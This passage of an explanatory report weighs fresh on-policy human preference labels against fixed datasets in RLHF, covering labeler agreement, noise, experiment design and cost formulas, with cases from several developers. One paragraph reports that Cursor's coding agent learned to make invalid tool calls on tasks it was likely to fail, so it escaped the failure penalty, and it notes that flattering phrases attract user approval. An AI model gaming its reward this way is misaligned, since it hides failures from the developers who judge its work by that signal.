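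A simulated judge's choices can also differ systematically from people's. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. When a participant strongly preferred one answer, several Skywork reward models picked the same one only 58.8% of the time on average, and a prompted language model did so 59.6% of the time. These automatic judges chose the personalized answer substantially more often than the participants did. Tastes in personalization vary a lot, so the mismatch is probably smaller for ordinary questions. Singhal and colleagues used an earlier Skywork model as the labeler in their experiment.

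Testing on held-out prompts prevents a policy from scoring well by memorizing answers, which is a risk in Tang and colleagues' results because they used training prompts. Held-out prompts don't correct for the simulator's preferences, since a simulator that scores praise too highly will do so on new prompts too.

### How often people agree

Human labels are also a noisy standard. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, researchers choosing the best of four responses agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summarization. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on choices between two responses. They suspect the roughly 320 comparisons in this check were unrepresentative, because their reward model also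 did worse on them than on the full test set.

Larger samples show somewhat higher agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts.

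A model that learns from these labels could exceed 71.4%, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit. If a share $p$ of people prefer one response, two people chosen at random agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 71.4% could mean that, in every pair, about 83% of experts prefer the same response. A model that always picked the majority's choice would then match an individual expert about 83% of the time.

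### Why noise may affect fresh labels more

A starting model often writes one good response and one poor one to the same prompt. After several rounds of training, it is more likely to write two fairly good ones, which are harder to choose between. Ziegler and colleagues point out that similar pairs matter a lot in their training because both responses come from the same policy.

Bai and colleagues found a related pattern in their reward models. When they tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They attribute this to a combination of three effects: better responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. Fresh labels directly address only the shortage of good responses in the data.

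Recent measurements with people are consistent with this. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts rank research reports from six systems. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, or 82.9% when ties were treated more leniently. Agreement between experts was substantially higher when the comparison included only three systems of clearly different quality, and agreement between the experts and an automatic judge also rose.

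In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated some of their own judgments after three days. They chose the same side in 17 of 29 pairs (58.6%) where their first preference was slight, and in 34 of 46 (73.9%) where it was strong. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance. The researchers had selected pairs whose two sides differed substantially, so people might be even less consistent when comparing two samples from one policy.

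People often see no difference between two answers. In an experiment for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called 39 of 96 pairs of answers equally good and agreed with an automatic judge on 72% of the other 57. A simulated labeler that has to choose a winner would pick one for the 39 ties too.

None of these experiments compares agreement on pairs from a starting model with agreement on pairs from a policy trained from that model, so the extra noise in fresh labels could be large or small.

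### How many labels settle one pair

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer one of two responses. For a majority vote to pick that response 95% of the time, the number of independent labels needed is about

$$n\approx\frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

The 1.645 is the number of standard errors for one-sided 95% confidence. If 80% of people prefer one response in a pair, about 5 labels are enough. It takes about 65 if 60% prefer it, and about 270 if 55% do. A batch of 5,000 labels could settle 1,000 pairs with an 80–20 split, but only about 77 with a 60–40 split.

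Similar responses are easier to rank with a simulated labeler that never makes mistakes than with human labelers. If two responses differ by 0.1 points of reward, labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose the better one 52.5% of the time, so it takes about 1,080 labels for a majority to reliably favor it. The simulated labeler in Singhal and colleagues' experiment identifies the better response with one label. AERO skips pairs it predicts are near-ties, so it may depend less on error-free labels than methods that label random pairs.

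### What a close pair can still teach

A reward model combines evidence from many prompts, so no single pair needs a reliable label. In the praise example, suppose 60% of labelers prefer the response without praise. Establishing that preference reliably takes 65 informative pairs, and the fixed dataset has only about 40. The fresh dataset has 2,500, which is far more than enough if other differences between the responses average out, even though each label is just as noisy.

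Close pairs also keep the advantage they have under Bradley–Terry, where one label's information about the size of the reward difference is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for a 60–40 split and 0.16 for an 80–20 split. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.2 points takes about 104 labels for the first pair and 156 for the second. The direction of the preference is harder to establish for the 60–40 pair because the difference is much smaller, about 0.4 points instead of 1.4. The smaller difference also means that choosing the wrong response from that pair loses less reward.

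The simulated labeler in Asghari and colleagues' experiment had noise from close pairs, and collecting labels in rounds still beat collecting them all at the start. If human mistakes follow a similar pattern, this noise doesn't have to cancel the advantage of fresh labels.

Simulated judges may not predict results with human labelers. People who see little difference between two responses might pick the longer one or the first one they read. Combining many labels averages out random mistakes but makes a shared habit easier for the reward model to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labelers' answers often express no genuine preference. If labelers rely on these habits more as the responses become more alike, the policy will learn more about those habits and less about quality in later rounds.

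Adding random label reversals to a simulation doesn't test the effect of noise that particularly hurts close pairs. Reversing a quarter of the labels leaves about 24% of the information in a pair whose labels split 60–40 and 18% in one whose labels split 80–20, so the closer pair loses slightly less.

Developers can keep out some of these habits by discarding weak preferences, but this can leave them with much less data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model on only the 291 strong preferences among its 821 usable judgments. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the discarded judgments contained useful information.

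### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment would collect 20,000 human labels for each arm. In the fixed arm, all the labeled pairs would come from the starting model. In the fresh arm, labelers would judge four rounds of 5,000 pairs, and the pairs in each round after the first would come from the latest policy. Both arms would fit a reward model and train the policy on its own samples, with the same algorithm, prompts, KL penalty and amount of policy training.

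The experimenters should collect both kinds of label over the same weeks and mix the pairs in one queue, without telling labelers which arm a pair belongs to. Otherwise, a change in the workforce like the one at Anthropic could affect one arm more than the other. They should also send about 5% of each round's pairs to five labelers each, and count the repeats toward the 20,000. The repeats would show whether labelers agree less as the policy improves.

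Repeated runs are essential. One of Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models lost 40–60 to a model with half as many fresh labels, so chance in training might easily shift a win rate by 10 points. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the model trained on fresh labels would need an average win rate of about 60% over five pairs of runs, or about 56% over ten, to rule out chance at the 5% level.

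Each repetition of the fresh arm needs its own labels, because each policy writes different responses. Both arms can share the first 5,000 labels, so a pair of runs needs 35,000 labels and five pairs need 175,000. The costs reported by Dubois and colleagues imply about 30 cents per human label, so five pairs would cost $52,500 before grading. Labels for long technical answers would cost far more. Hwang and colleagues' experts earned about $31 an hour and took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports.

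The graders should be different people from the labelers, preferably from another supplier. They should judge responses to prompts that neither arm used in training, with ties allowed, and grade several checkpoints from each run at similar KL divergences.

Repeating both the fresh-label and fixed-dataset arms with a simulated labeler would add little to the cost of labeling. If the same human graders also judged the resulting policies, the results would show how much to discount the advantage of fresh labels in other simulations. Another fixed-dataset arm with 40,000 human labels would show whether the label efficiency ratio is above or below 2.

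## How developers decide whether to pay for another round

Developers don't have the results of such an experiment when they decide whether to buy more labels. Several have explained why they keep collecting labels on their current models' responses, but they mostly cite the accuracy of the reward model or changes in the product, not cost. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers assume the best data comes from recent versions of the model, although the need for it is "not well documented". It estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions.

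### The reasons developers have given

Bai and colleagues updated Anthropic's models roughly every week in 2022 to collect more examples of very good responses, because their reward model was less reliable on those. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they showed crowdworkers several versions of the model at once. They don't explain why they chose a week, but a much shorter cycle would probably have changed the reward model very little, since the online data came to about 4,400 helpfulness comparisons a week, on top of nearly 100,000 older ones.

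*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes its setting as offline, but OpenAI's researchers alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining on all the labels so far. In an earlier OpenAI project with continuous collection, labelers and researchers had ended up with different ideas of a good summary. To get more accurate labels, the researchers switched to large batches and stayed in close contact with labelers.

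Many of these "offline" labels were fresh. About 14,700 of the roughly 64,700 comparisons used to train the final reward model included a summary from a PPO policy, according to the paper's list of sources. The researchers had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample.

Meta also collected labels for its Llama models in rounds. *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches, with new labels on the latest models' outputs to keep the reward model accurate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds with new labels in each.

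*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers can't train directly on how much people use the product, so they train a reward model on annotators' comparisons of responses. They expect the reward model to be reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on, so they make a modest update, collect new data and repeat. In weeklong tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, which isn't the same as quality. Some versions also added features such as image generation, so the tests don't isolate the effect of fresh labels.

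Airbnb collects new labels from live work mainly because its product features, policies and users' preferences keep changing. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which customer support agents pick the better of two suggested replies while handling a case. A change in refund policy, for example, can make an old label wrong even if the model hasn't changed. Updating the models used to take three months and now takes weeks. The 40 agents in the trial each labeled about 11 cases a day and remained about as productive as colleagues who labeled none.

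### Learning from what users do

Cursor, which makes a code editor, learns from its users' behavior instead of paying labelers. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, and users accept or reject the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the math behind the training method assumes the current version of the model made the suggestions. As they describe it, no reward model scores those suggestions, so Cursor can't get on-policy samples without also getting fresh feedback. After each update, it therefore has to release the new version and see how users respond. A cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

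In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process for Cursor's coding agent that can produce a new version as often as every five hours. They explain that each update needs a large batch of user feedback because the feedback is noisy, and that training on an older version's data would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. In a test with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

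Feedback from users costs little per judgment, but a model can learn to exploit it. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattering phrases are common, so they use such signals only to help select training examples and rely mainly on trained annotators for the reward.

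### When fresh labels cost less

Suppose a developer needs $n$ fixed labels, at a price of $c$ each, to reach some level of quality. With a label efficiency ratio of $e$, the developer could reach the same level with $n/e$ fresh labels at a price of $c'$ each. If the developer buys these over $k$ rounds and each round has a fixed cost of $F$, fresh labels are cheaper when

$$\frac{n}{e}\,c' + kF \;<\; nc$$

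The cost $F$ should include only work that a single collection wouldn't need, such as extra retraining and testing. The price $c'$ may be higher than $c$. For example, crowdworkers at Anthropic complained about slower responses when the system generated several candidates and showed only the best, and Bai and colleagues raised their pay.

In an example with assumed prices, a developer can buy 100,000 fixed labels at $1 each, or collect fresh labels at $1.10 each plus $10,000 for each of four rounds. If $e=1.3$, the developer needs about 76,900 fresh labels to match them, which cost $84,600. The rounds bring the total to $124,600, so the fixed labels are cheaper by $24,600. If $e=10$, the developer needs only 10,000 fresh labels, and the total is $51,000, which is $49,000 less than the fixed labels cost.

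Solving the condition for $e$ gives the lowest ratio at which fresh labels are worth buying:

$$e \;>\; \frac{c'/c}{1-kF/(nc)}$$

Here the threshold for $e$ is about 1.8. If the rounds alone cost as much as all the fixed labels, no value of $e$ is high enough. Larger projects can save money at a lower $e$ because they spread the cost of the rounds over more labels. Fresh labels become cheaper only when they replace more than 260,000 fixed labels at $e=1.3$, or more than about 45,000 at $e=10$.

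A developer can't assume that a gain measured with very frequent updates will hold with only four rounds. Asghari and colleagues reported their tenfold gain with a simulated labeler and an update after every 64 labels. Buying 10,000 labels that way would take about 156 rounds. The developer in the example would save money only if each round cost less than about $570, which would require an almost fully automatic process.

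### The cost of delay and the value of reuse

Collecting labels in rounds can delay a release, and labels on one model's responses may be less useful for the next model. Let $D$ be the cost of delay per round, and let $V$ and $V'$ be what the fixed and fresh labels are worth to later projects. The condition becomes

$$\frac{n}{e}\,c' + k(F+D) - V' \;<\; nc - V$$

Suppose each round takes two weeks and each week of delay costs $5,000. Suppose also that each fixed label saves later projects 30 cents and each fresh one saves 10 cents. These figures are also assumed:

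| | Fixed labels | Fresh labels, $e=1.3$ | Fresh labels, $e=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | $100,000 | $84,600 | $11,000 |
| Fixed cost of four rounds | none | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Delay | none | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Value to later projects | −$30,000 | −$7,700 | −$1,000 |
| Net cost | $70,000 | $156,900 | $90,000 |

Fixed labels are now the better choice even if one fresh label is as useful as ten fixed ones. This result depends heavily on the price of a label. If experts did the labeling and every per-label amount were five times higher, the net costs would be $350,000 for fixed labels, about $465,000 for fresh labels at $e=1.3$, and $130,000 for fresh labels at $e=10$.

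Using a fixed dataset can also delay improvements. Collecting 100,000 labels takes longer than collecting 10,000, and a developer who works in rounds can release an improved model after each round. At Airbnb, the offline process was slower.

Fresh labels may keep more of their value than the example assumes. For Llama 3, Meta trained each new reward model on all the preference data available but used only the latest batches for DPO. Old labels therefore remained useful for judging responses after Meta had stopped training the policy on them directly. Zhao and colleagues found that their system retrieved relevant documents more precisely when trained on old and new labels together than on new ones alone, even for recent cases. In each example, the labels were reused for later versions of the same system, so neither shows how useful they would be for an unrelated model.

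### Use the existing reward model first

A developer who has trained only on fixed pairs should first fit a reward model to those labels, if none exists, and use it to train the policy on the policy's own samples. This takes compute but no new training labels. People should then compare the new policy's outputs with the old one's, because the reward score can rise without the outputs improving. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2 percentage points.

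If people prefer the new policy, the existing labels were still useful, and the developer can postpone buying more. If the reward score rises but people see no improvement, the reward model has probably become unreliable for the policy's current responses, which is a reason to collect fresh labels. If neither improves, the training settings may be poor, or the policy may almost never write a good response. If good responses are that rare, more labels on its ordinary responses wouldn't help much either.

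Too large an update can produce a result that looks like drift. On user conversations, Meta's reward model scored version 12 of the character model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations the figure was only 43.7%, and in the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too aggressively against the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. That limit comes from a few releases of one product, so other developers would need to find their own.

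Newer prompts may also help without new labels. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a checkpoint on conversations with their latest model and another copy on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, engagement per active user was 10.6% higher with the model trained on the newer conversations. Part of that gain may come from matching what users currently talk about, rather than how the current model writes.

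### Test the reward model on current responses

If training on the policy's own samples no longer helps, the developer can buy perhaps 1,000 labels on responses from the current policy and check how often the reward model predicts the labeler's choice. Meta held out 1,000 labels from each batch for Llama 2. At an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 3.4 with 200.

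The results from Meta's character models show how large the drop can be. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models in late 2024, each on all the labels collected by that date, and tested them on every batch. These figures are for annotators judging existing conversations:

| Latest labels in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
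| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The November model was 61.9% accurate on the December batch, and adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy to 74.2%. When annotators themselves chatted with the characters, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 66.9%. A drop in accuracy on new data, followed by a recovery after training on it, is a good reason for another round, because the reward model learned something from the new labels that it hadn't learned from the old ones.

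However, the September model did about equally badly on all three later batches. If the policy's gradual change were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling from one batch to the next. Each batch may have had its own mix of conversations and sources of responses, so the recovery may partly come from learning the quirks of a particular batch.

Low accuracy can also mean that the pairs are harder. Anthropic's final reward model was least accurate on online data, even though it had trained on such data. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched labelers' choices on 80.7% of pairs where one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the labeler was unsure. If a test set made up of these two kinds of pairs went from 50% clear pairs to 20%, accuracy would fall from about 68% to 60% with no change in the reward model. Developers should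 ask labelers how strong each preference is, and compare accuracy on old and new pairs of similar strength.

Noisy test labels can also hide a real improvement. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. When they tested on one randomly chosen label per pair, training on the pairs with unanimous labels left a reward model's accuracy at 59.0%. When they tested only on unanimous pairs, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. A reward model trained on single labels did about as well on that test, at 71.0%. It therefore makes sense to buy one label per pair for training and several per pair for testing, although unanimous pairs are easier, so testing only on them may miss mistakes on close pairs.

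Changes in the labelers can distort the result too. In most batches, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* included comparisons between summaries from the supervised baseline and human-written ones. Labelers chose each kind at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that their standards hadn't shifted.

### Buy equal numbers of fixed and fresh labels

A drop in accuracy shows that the reward model has a problem, but it doesn't show that fresh labels are the cheapest fix. To find out, the developer could buy 2,000 labels on the starting model's responses and 2,000 on the current model's, using the same prompts and labelers. The developer can then add each set separately to the existing data, train a reward model on each combined dataset, and train a policy with each reward model. Afterwards, all 4,000 labels can go into the training data.

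If people clearly prefer the policy trained on the fresh labels to the one trained on the fixed set, another round is probably worth paying for. If both sets help equally, fixed labels are the better choice because they avoid the cost of extra rounds. If neither helps, the developer should probably spend the money on something else.

The developer should compare policies rather than reward models, because a reward model has an advantage when tested on responses like those it was trained on, whether they come from the current policy or the starting model. Adding a small number of labels also gives only a rough estimate of $e$. Suppose the fixed labels raise the win rate over the existing policy by 1 point and the fresh ones by 3, which suggests a ratio of about 3. With 1,000 comparisons for each new policy, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the two kinds of label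 could easily be equally useful. Training each policy several times reduces the effect of chance without requiring more training labels.

Even an accurate result from a small trial may not predict the effect of a full round. If the developer already has 50,000 labels, another 2,000 may be too few to change the reward model noticeably. But the first fresh labels after a long gap may correct the worst errors, and later ones may add less.

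Airbnb's comparison shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of live labeling. Training on live labels gave a helpfulness score of 0.713, compared with 0.691 for labels from the old offline process. But the live labels were also more consistent, with an agreement score of 0.832 against 0.635, and the test cases came from the live data. When agents used the same tool but labeled after the conversation ended, their labels were about as consistent as those made during it. The gain in consistency therefore probably came from the tool, or from agents judging their own cases, rather than from labeling during the conversation.

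### When to stop

Another round is worth buying only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement the developer expects from the next round, in percentage points of human win rate over the current policy, and let $v$ be the value of one point. If the round would buy $m$ labels, the developer should stop when

$$v\,\Delta \;<\; mc' + F + D$$

In the example with $e=10$, each round costs $22,750, including $2,750 for 2,500 labels. If a point is worth $5,000, which is again an assumption, the next round has to add about 4.6 points to break even. Labels account for only 12% of the cost, so fewer, larger rounds would be better value unless they greatly reduced the advantage of fresh labels.

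The last round's gain is a natural estimate of $\Delta$, but one bad round isn't enough evidence to stop. Two releases after version 12 failed, Meta's character model had its largest gain in the share of people using it (8.8%), and engagement per active user rose by 11.2%. Finding out why a round failed and averaging the gains over two or three rounds is safer than relying on the last round alone.

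Rising reward-model accuracy can lead developers to the opposite mistake, collecting labels for too long. The Llama 2 developers saw accuracy still improving as they added labels, and took this as a sign that more labels would help. More labels may help but still not be worth their price. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels. Under that pattern, accuracy never levels off, but each further point takes more labels than the one before. If each point takes a doubling of the dataset, going from 50,000 labels to 100,000 adds one point, and the next point takes another 100,000.

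Developers may also get more from spending the money on something else. During supervised training for Llama 2, Meta stopped buying human-written example answers after 27,540. Its researchers had compared 180 of them with the model's own answers, found that the model's were often competitive, and decided to put more of the annotation effort into preference labels.
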